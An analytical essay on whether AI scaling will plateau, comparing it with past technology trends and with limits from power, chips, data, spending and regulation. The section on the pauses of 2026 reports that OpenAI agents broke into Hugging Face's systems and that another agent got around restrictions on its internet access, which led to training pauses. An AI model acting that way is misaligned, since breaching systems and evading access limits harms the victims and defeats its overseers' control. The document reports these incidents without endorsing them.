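Caves also offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. The dogs belonged to people in Caves's department and were all more than ten years old. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to one picked at random from the full list of dogs. All six died before reaching twice the age they were when Caves offered the bet.

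Heninger's dates allow a rough version of Caves's calculation for technology. Of the 21 periods of progress that reached seven years, two had ended by year nine. For 19 of the 21, the data cover the first fourteen years, and seven of those 19 ended within that time. The table compares these rates with those expected under Lindy's law and under a constant yearly risk of ending, regardless of age.

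| Basis for the estimate | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Heninger's periods of progress | 10% | 37% |
| Constant yearly risk, average life of 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Lindy's law, median remaining life equals age | 22% | 50% |
| Lindy's law, mean remaining life equals age | 40% | 75% |

Twenty-one cases chosen by eye can't show which row is right, but they suggest that Alexander's 22% is not especially generous to AI.

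The start date matters as much as the formula, and Alexander concedes that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks on the way to today's language models for a different purpose, but most of them could also serve as starting points.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reason before answering (2024) | 2 | 50% |
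| Chatbots trained on human preferences (2022) | 4 | 33% |
| Alexander's date for AI scaling (2019) | 7 | 22% |
| The Transformer (2017) | 9 | 18% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 11% |
| Neural networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 3% |

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) give some support for the early dates. They combined AI benchmarks, patents and publications into a long-run index and found exponential growth at roughly constant rates over long periods. But Alexander's own wording favors a late date, because he writes that the time until a trend next changes shape should be about as long as the time since it last did. If Epoch AI is right that progress sped up in April 2024, the trend was about two years old when he wrote, and his rule gives an even chance of another change within two years, possibly a further acceleration.

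Gott's rule also requires that people encounter a trend at a random time, as Gott encountered the Berlin Wall. Forecasters don't encounter AI scaling this way, because people study a trend once it has become important. Far more of them were asking about AI scaling in its seventh year than in its first. If interest grows until a trend stops, most people who ask how long it will last will ask near its end, and the rule will make them too optimistic.

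Knowledge of what causes a trend should also replace Lindy's law, as Alexander agrees. By 2004 clock speeds had been rising for 25 years, so Lindy's law implied only a 7% chance that they would stop rising within two years, but the limit of air cooling was a good reason to put the chance much higher. Lindy's law is a fair answer to someone who claims to know nothing about AI and still expects it to stall soon, but it is a poor substitute for examining the chips, data and money that AI progress depends on.

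### Extrapolating the costs of many technologies

Larger datasets let us measure how wrong a forecaster would have been to assume that a trend would continue. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compiled the costs of 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, it forecast later costs using only earlier ones. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, the paper predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

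Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how such errors grow. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. If a bad year raises the cost, later improvement starts from the higher level, so the shocks add up. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that the average will continue. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, divided by the estimate of K², is

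((m − 1) / (m − 3)) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the second bracket comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate. The τ²/m term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data. Someone with seven years of AI data forecasting ten years ahead should therefore worry more about having the wrong growth rate than about new shocks.

Farmer and Lafond's example is the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years (μ = −0.10, K = 0.15) and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. The forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 · exp(−1.7), or about $0.15. The formula gives a squared error of 27.5 · K², which is a typical error of 0.79 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.2. But good and bad years tend to come in runs, which raises the typical error to about 1.03, or a factor of 2.8. The chance that the 2030 price will be no lower than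 the 2013 price is about 5%, because the forecast would have to be wrong by 1.7, which is 1.65 times the typical error.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts that each used six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The version that allows for runs of good and bad years fitted well. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, which is consistent with some of the curves flattening, though few of the records are long enough to show this clearly.

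Some trends did break, and the errors include those breaks. For costs, assuming that a trend will continue has worked fairly well for about a decade. The results were less encouraging in Sood and colleagues' test, where a forecast of no change beat nearly every other model, but they measured the best product on sale, not unit cost.

However, the choice of technologies is biased toward this result. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because they showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. That test could exclude technologies that improved for a few years and then stalled for many, which are the most important cases for judging how often trends stop. About three quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the oil crisis made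 many chemicals more expensive.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57% a year, and its yearly changes were the most erratic. METR's time horizon has grown faster than any cost in the dataset has fallen. If the same relation holds for AI, a forecaster should expect large errors in either direction.

### How unusual fast growth is

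Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has focused on how fast technologies improve. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* reports that performance improves exponentially at rates from 3% to 65% a year, depending on the field. According to IPWatchdog, a patent news site, the fastest-improving of 28 fields the group analysed included optical and wireless communications, 3-D printing and magnetic resonance imaging, while batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines improved more slowly.

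The group later used patents to estimate rates of improvement for 1,757 fields. The think tank ITIF (2020) summarised the results and reported that more than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, so they take about six years or more to double. An AI time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 230% a year. Patents give only indirect estimates, but AI is clearly improving far faster than is typical, and most records of how long trends last come from much slower technologies.

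### Years, doublings or effort

A trend's age in years is a poor guide to how much the technology has improved. Over 20 years, the average in Heninger's data, a technology improves 1.8-fold at 3% a year and 22,000-fold at 65%. The last column shows how long the compute used to train the largest AI models would take to grow by as much as each of these older trends did, if it grew fivefold a year.

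| Trend | Years | Total change | Doublings | Time at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruising speed, 1936–1958 | 22 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 | 7 months |
| Processor clock speed, 1979–2004 | 25 | 750-fold | 9.6 | 4 years |
| Intensity of artificial light, 1960–1976 | 16 | 10-billion-fold | 33 | 14 years |
| Fall in the cost of computing, 1850–2006 | 156 | 7-trillion-fold | 43 | 18 years |

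If training compute grew fivefold a year for twenty years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^14. Clock speeds rose less than a thousandfold before they stalled. Even if hardware delivered twice as much computation per dollar every two years, spending would have to rise more than 90-billion-fold. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost hundreds of thousands of times the world's yearly output. Yet Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 26% chance of lasting another twenty years, because the formula doesn't account for how fast the trend is growing.

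If a single trend grows at a steady rate, a forecaster can measure its age in years or doublings and get the same answer, because each doubling takes the same time. Measuring its age by total effort gives a very different answer. At fivefold growth a year, the total compute that developers have ever used doubles in about five months. Lindy's law applied to that total gives a 50% chance that the trend stops within five months and a 96% chance that it stops within two years. The same calculation would have been wrong in every two-year period since 2019, so total effort seems to be a poor measure of a trend's age in AI.

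Measuring a trend's length in doublings of compute makes more sense if each doubling brings a similar gain. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found this pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, where performance improved linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Years are at least comparable across charts, whereas doublings of performance depend on the scale. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index describe much the same progress, but the first doubles while the second rises by a number of points each year.

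Trends in an input such as compute are better measured in doublings than in years, because someone has to pay for each doubling. For capability, the choice depends on whether progress comes with time or with effort, and the historical data do little to settle this. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law, a power law in cumulative production, forecast costs only slightly better than an exponential in time, the general form of Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reached the same result with a different statistical model.

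Sahal explained in 1979 why it is so hard to separate Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, from Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production. If cost falls as exp(−ct) while cumulative production grows as exp(gt), cost is also proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −c/g, so both laws fit. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies in Nagy and colleagues' database. The laws would give different forecasts for AI if spending on compute levelled off, since progress would continue at its old pace under Moore's law and slow down under Wright's. The database has too few technologies whose production stopped growing to show which forecast would be right.

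## What stopped past trends and what could stop AI scaling

Past trends stopped for four main reasons: physical limits, rising cost, demand saturation (buyers stop paying for more performance), and regulation or public resistance. These causes often act together. For example, clock speeds levelled off because leakage current stopped chip makers from lowering voltages and hardly anyone would pay to cool a hotter chip. The causes are still worth separating because they leave different signs and some are much easier to reverse.

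### Power, chips and data

A physical limit comes from a law of nature or a property of a material. A sign of one is that competitors stall at about the same level even though they keep spending. The limit is permanent, so progress resumes only if engineers find a design it doesn't apply to.

Most of the limits on AI that are called physical are shortages. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four constraints: electric power, chip production, data and latency. Only latency resembles a law of nature. Each training step has to pass through the network's layers in order, which takes a minimum time, and developers gain little by processing more than a certain amount of data per step. Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap a training run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations. It judged that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's,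 would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint and chips the next.

At the fourfold annual growth the study assumed, that figure implies about 8 × 10^26 operations for 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. As far as outsiders can tell, scaling is roughly on the projected path, though not at every company. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of making each GPT about a hundred times larger than the last.

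Power has kept up too. The study expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 could supply about 1.04 gigawatts to its computers, and Microsoft plans to finish a 2.26-gigawatt site in 2028. But a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 6 gigawatts, so developers would have to build much bigger sites or spread the run over several.

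Delays in getting electricity are a bigger obstacle than its price. The 2024 study projected that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, which developers could afford. But a new American transmission line typically takes about ten years, and new power stations were waiting about five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow as sites get bigger, because a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

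Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute has grown even faster, at fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, but runs can't get much longer because one that lasts too long uses outdated methods. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would slow to roughly threefold unless developers added chips faster.

Chips were scarce for the reasons the 2024 study gave. Epoch AI found that packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, limited production in late 2024, and that high-bandwidth memory limited it through 2025. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Since a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year,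 this implies that spending on chips has grown by about 68% a year. That is within the 30% to 100% a year that the study projected for chip production, though spending and production are not quite the same measure.

Leading developers' compute has grown faster than chip production because they have taken a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute at about fourfold a year. If the three companies started with a quarter of all compute and grew at that rate while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it in about three years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip makers' output.

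A shortage of data doesn't stop developers from using more compute, but it reduces what they get for it. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, 30 times as many as the largest known training set, and that developers would use them up in about five years. Images and video might triple the supply. Narayanan and colleagues think the readily available data is mostly used up, which is compatible with the study's estimate if much of the remaining text is poor or hard to get. The LessWrong post projects that a model in 2028 will need 4.5 times as much data as it will have, so a 30-fold increase in effective compute might be worth only a 20-fold increase.

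### Spending and returns

Rising costs stop a trend when each improvement costs more than the last and investors or customers eventually refuse to pay. The signs are spending that grows much faster than results, as in drug research, and then flat budgets. The plateau often ends when someone finds a cheaper method or the product's price rises.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that the scaling laws people cite as good news describe very poor returns. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and error falls very slowly as compute grows. Ord says better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any point on the curve, but each improvement still takes many times more compute than the last. He used Epoch AI's estimates that compute grew fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. With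 a scaling exponent of 0.05, extra compute alone lowers the error by about 7% a year, and the two together lower it by about 12%.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but customers don't buy lower prediction error. He concedes that revenue could grow faster than compute even if error falls slowly, and that the builders of a system able to do half the world's work could afford enormous bills. The ratio of spending to revenue is a better test of whether the returns are poor. Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May, five times its level at the end of 2025. If revenue has not fallen since, compute takes at most about 85% of it. That leaves little for salaries and everything else, but the growth in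 revenue suggests that customers are still paying for improvement.

But this growth rate can't last. If Anthropic's bill kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion a year later. By comparison, the largest cloud companies together planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Unless revenue grows to a size no company has ever approached, spending will slow within about three years.

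Much of the money for AI scaling is now borrowed. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Anthropic announced that programme when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

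That conclusion is reasonable for now, but the lenders were relying largely on Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the deployment, agreed to cover part of the losses on all but $4.5 billion (9%) of the debt. Lenders charged 8.5% on that unsupported debt and 5.75% on the largest part that Broadcom supports, though the supported debt also gets repaid first. A widening gap between such rates would point to a cost limit before any slowdown in model progress.

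### Buyers who have enough

Demand can saturate even when improvement is cheap. Adner and Levinthal (2001), in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, give each buyer a minimum level of performance, below which a product is worthless to them, and diminishing benefits above it. The most a buyer will pay is

P = P0 · B^(γ/(1 − γ))

where P0 is the price they would pay for a product that just meets their needs, B is 1 plus the performance beyond that minimum, and γ is the weight they give to performance. In the published simulations γ is 0.2, so the exponent is 0.25. Raising B from 1 to 16 then only doubles what the buyer will pay.

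Two simulated firms sold to a hundred such buyers and chose in each period whether to improve the product or cut its cost. In a typical run, they first improved it and raised the price, then cut the price to reach more people. From period 33 the price hardly changed, but performance kept rising. Buyers would pay almost nothing extra for a better product, but they still chose the better of two at the same price, so both firms had to keep improving theirs. The personal computer market followed this pattern from 1992 to 1996, when computing power more than quadrupled at a steady price of around $2,000.

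The model is less reassuring for AI than it seems, because it assumes that every improvement costs the same small amount, while each new generation of AI costs developers several times more than the last. If buyers stopped paying a premium, competition might push developers to keep improving their systems at a loss for a while, but not for many generations.

The sign of saturation would be a shrinking premium for the best model, with customers staying on cheaper models after a better one comes out. Saturation can reverse if someone finds a use that needs more performance, as happened when graphics processors began to be used for neural networks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold. It predicts that everyday users will move to smaller models as the price of the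 best ones rises. These estimates are rough, and they include many Google search summaries that users don't pay for directly.

Revenue is better evidence of willingness to pay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Despite that competition, Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Its customers had not settled for the cheapest adequate model, though they may have been paying for reliability and support as much as for the extra capability.

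### Nuclear power and the price of regulation

Regulation stops a trend by forbidding a product or by making it slower and more expensive to build. The clearest sign that regulation is responsible is that the same technology does better under different rules. A government can repeal a rule quickly, but suppliers and skilled workers take longer to return.

Nuclear power is the most disputed example. American reactors finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island typically cost two to three times as much as those finished before it. Regulators demanded changes to plants already under construction, and delay itself added interest costs. If a company spreads its spending evenly over construction and borrows at 10%, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 87% to the cost of one that takes twelve.

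People who blame regulation point to other countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) reported that costs rose much less in several of them and fell in South Korea. Critics replied that these figures left out interest during construction and that nobody had independently audited the Korean ones. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed more than half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. It found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings.

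The disagreement is partly about how to classify costs, since a new safety rule can create soft costs by forcing engineers to redesign a half-built plant. But costs were already rising before the accident. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion, although regulators had approved the basic design in advance. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the increase, and poor construction management explains much of the rest.

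### The pauses of 2026

AI developers imposed the main restraints of 2026 on themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports the company suspended other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also dropped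 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

A short pause has little effect on a fast trend. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a two-week delay leaves it less than 5% lower than it would have been. An open-ended pause could matter much more, but if rivals continue, it mostly changes who leads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore called for coordination across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

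The new laws are weaker than the companies' own pauses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't limit their compute. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Opposition to data centres may matter sooner, because it can delay the power supply. A New York Times article quoted in the newsletter *Weekly* (2026) describes a backlash against the building boom. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI might depart from its trend.

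### Limits on inputs and limits on capability

Power, chips and money limit the inputs to AI. Poor data and diminishing returns limit how much capability developers get from those inputs. Weak demand would reduce revenue and therefore inputs, while withholding a release limits only the capability the public can use. Limits on inputs would slow progress but might not end it. On the figures Ord used, if compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still lower the error by about 5% a year, a little under half the previous rate. The true rate would probably be lower, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

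| Cause | Past case | AI counterpart | Evidence in 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Processor voltage | Latency; shortages of power, chips and data | Largest site just over 1 gigawatt; new chip capacity growing 2.5-fold a year; possible data shortage by 2028 | Mostly inputs; data limits capability |
| Rising cost | Drug research; rockets before reuse | Capital spending; diminishing returns to compute | Cloud companies' spending on course to exceed operating cash; lenders willing when suppliers share the risk | Inputs, and capability per dollar |
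| Demand saturation | Personal computers in the 1990s, though performance kept rising | Users satisfied with cheaper models | Token use growing about tenfold a year; Anthropic's revenue up fivefold in five months | Inputs, through revenue |
| Regulation or public resistance | Nuclear power; supersonic flight over land | Pauses, withheld models, opposition to data centres | Pauses at two developers; one shelved release; few binding limits on training | Inputs, and the capability available to the public |

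## Where AI differs from the technologies it is compared with

The causes that stopped older trends all have counterparts in AI, but AI differs from aircraft, processors and medicines in ways that affect how likely a plateau is and how easily anyone could recognise one.

### A quantity without a natural unit

A Boeing 787 is about 2.7 times as fast as a DC-3, and anyone who times them over the same distance will get that ratio in kilometres or miles. AI capability has no such unit, so evaluators have to build a measure from tasks. They choose the tasks, how much each one counts, and how to turn the results into a number.

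A score on a fixed set of tasks can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten if AI keeps improving. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, came close to that limit in 14 months. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. Errors like these can make scores level off below 100%, because a model may get no credit for a correct solution.

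Suppose that all the problems were equally hard and that ability rose at a steady rate between those two scores. On the usual logistic assumption,

ability = ln(score / (1 − score))

| Months after launch | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 3.5 | −1.3 | 22% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 59% |
| 10.5 | 2.0 | 89% |
| 14 | 3.7 | 97.6% |
| 17.5 | 5.4 | 99.5% |

Ability grows by the same amount in every row, but the score rises by more than 35 points in the second interval and by 2 in the last. Someone who saw only the last three scores would think progress was ending.

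Once AI models score near the top of a test, evaluators move to a harder one, on which scores start near zero again. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can draw a long trend line through scores from different tests. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by rating every task on how long it takes a person. The original version combined three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 snippets of software work, which take 1 to 30 seconds each, to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

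Earlier models have to be measured again when the tasks behind a scale like this change, whereas old aircraft don't have to be flown again when someone builds a faster one. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed different software to run.

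The choice of scale also determines the shape of the trend. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five more points on its index correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon:

new horizon = old horizon · 2^(points gained / 5)

When the index rises 15 points a year, it follows a straight line while the horizon grows eightfold a year, and neither is the true shape of progress. Even the claim that progress has sped up depends partly on the scale. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before is in index points per year, so if a point now represents less improvement than it did in 2024, some of the measured acceleration comes from the index.

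This doesn't make a plateau more or less likely, but it makes one harder to detect. Progress can seem to stop because models have saturated a test, and switching to tasks that suit the newest models can hide a real plateau.

### Inputs that can replace one another

AI developers can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes capability as depending on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

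Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, calculated in 2020 that the compute needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold saving each year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed had halved every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to a saving of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, or between about 6-fold and 150-fold over three years, so even the historical rate is poorly known. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

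The current rate at Anthropic may be far higher. Cotra infers from METR's findings that algorithmic savings there now grow as much in one year as they used to in two to three. If they previously grew threefold a year, they would now grow 9-fold to 27-fold a year.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of three each year, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If a chip shortage cut compute growth to twofold, algorithms would have to save a factor of 7.5 to maintain that pace. That would be difficult, but if algorithms kept improving at their previous rate, progress would slow rather than stop. According to extracts reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed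 several times as more data came in.

However, the inputs can only partly replace one another. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributed most of the savings it could explain from 2012 to 2023 to the switch from older networks to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. If compute stopped growing, part of what researchers now count as algorithmic progress would probably stop too.

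Older technologies, like AI, had inputs that could replace one another. Aircraft designers could extend an airliner's range with better engines, better wings or less weight. But none of these let them avoid the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound, and cruising speeds stayed below it. Substitution makes a plateau less likely when one input runs short, but it helps little when an obstacle affects every approach. For example, if no known method can teach AI good judgement about open-ended questions, more chips and data will not make up for that.

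### A working example at 20 watts

AI developers know that human-level intelligence is physically possible because the human brain achieves it, on about 20 watts. Any physical limit on intelligence must therefore be at or above the human level. Engineers who tried to build a cheap supersonic airliner had no comparable proof that one was possible.

The brain also gives a rough idea of how much hardware might be enough. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second could match the brain's performance, given the right software. He considered figures a hundred times lower or higher plausible. Nvidia's B200 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. It uses 50 times as much power as a brain, but a data centre can easily supply that. Finding the right software is probably harder than getting enough hardware.

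The brain offers little evidence about whether today's methods will reach human-level intelligence. The sun shows that fusion can release energy, but it holds its hot gas together by gravity, which no power station can copy. Brains may likewise rely on something that current AI systems lack. Naam notes that even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 150 million words, while the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. That gap could mean that researchers can still find ways to train models on far less data, or that they are using the wrong kind of system.

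Informed sceptics accept that machines could in principle do what people do, but dispute how fast and how far AI will develop. Williams (2026) counts Narayanan among them in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. In some fields, human ability is already no longer a useful benchmark. Williams reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have verified it.

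The existence of the human brain suggests that AI is unlikely to plateau permanently below human ability, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a temporary plateau. Some temporary plateaus in older technologies lasted for decades.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which no aircraft did. Chips are a partial precedent, because engineers have long used computers to design new processors. But this didn't speed up Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that chip makers came to need 18 times as much research effort to maintain the same pace, so the growing difficulty of the work outweighed any help from the computers.

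Anthropic classifies research tasks by how much Claude contributes. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Naam points out that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic rated the tasks with its own models, which is a reason for caution.

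OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures measure how much the researchers use AI, not how much it helps them. A survey came closer to measuring the benefit by asking what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

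Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, according to Cotra. Better models could account for some of the difference, but surveys of this kind are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI appears to speed programmers up.

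### Has the pace doubled?

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on test scores, which don't have the problems of self-reports. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR gave two reasons the estimate could be too high. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

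An acceleration doesn't have to come from AI doing research. On the three measures where Epoch AI found an acceleration in 2024, two separate straight lines fit best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. A new method produced that acceleration, at a time when AI could do little research by itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible causes of the latest acceleration. These may have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

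Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up research have changed quickly. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research progresses at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In August 2026 the company said its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the mid-July models already had. In September the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

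*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't believe this model meets the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a stock-market filing the next day, Anthropic says that it has met the threshold as a company, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The two statements are compatible, but they mean that Anthropic doesn't yet claim to have observed the doubling in a released model. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to describe its progress favourably.

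Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions in METR's report, saying they protect trade secrets and avoid helping others go faster.

### How strong the loop has to be

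If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra divides the growth of effective compute into c, the growth rate of training compute, and a, the growth rate of algorithmic savings. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, algorithmic savings must grow 2 + c/a times as fast as before, or 3 times as fast if the two parts used to contribute equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

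If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that compute doesn't grow any faster, then making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times, though she warns that this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, but given the record of such surveys, that adds little support.

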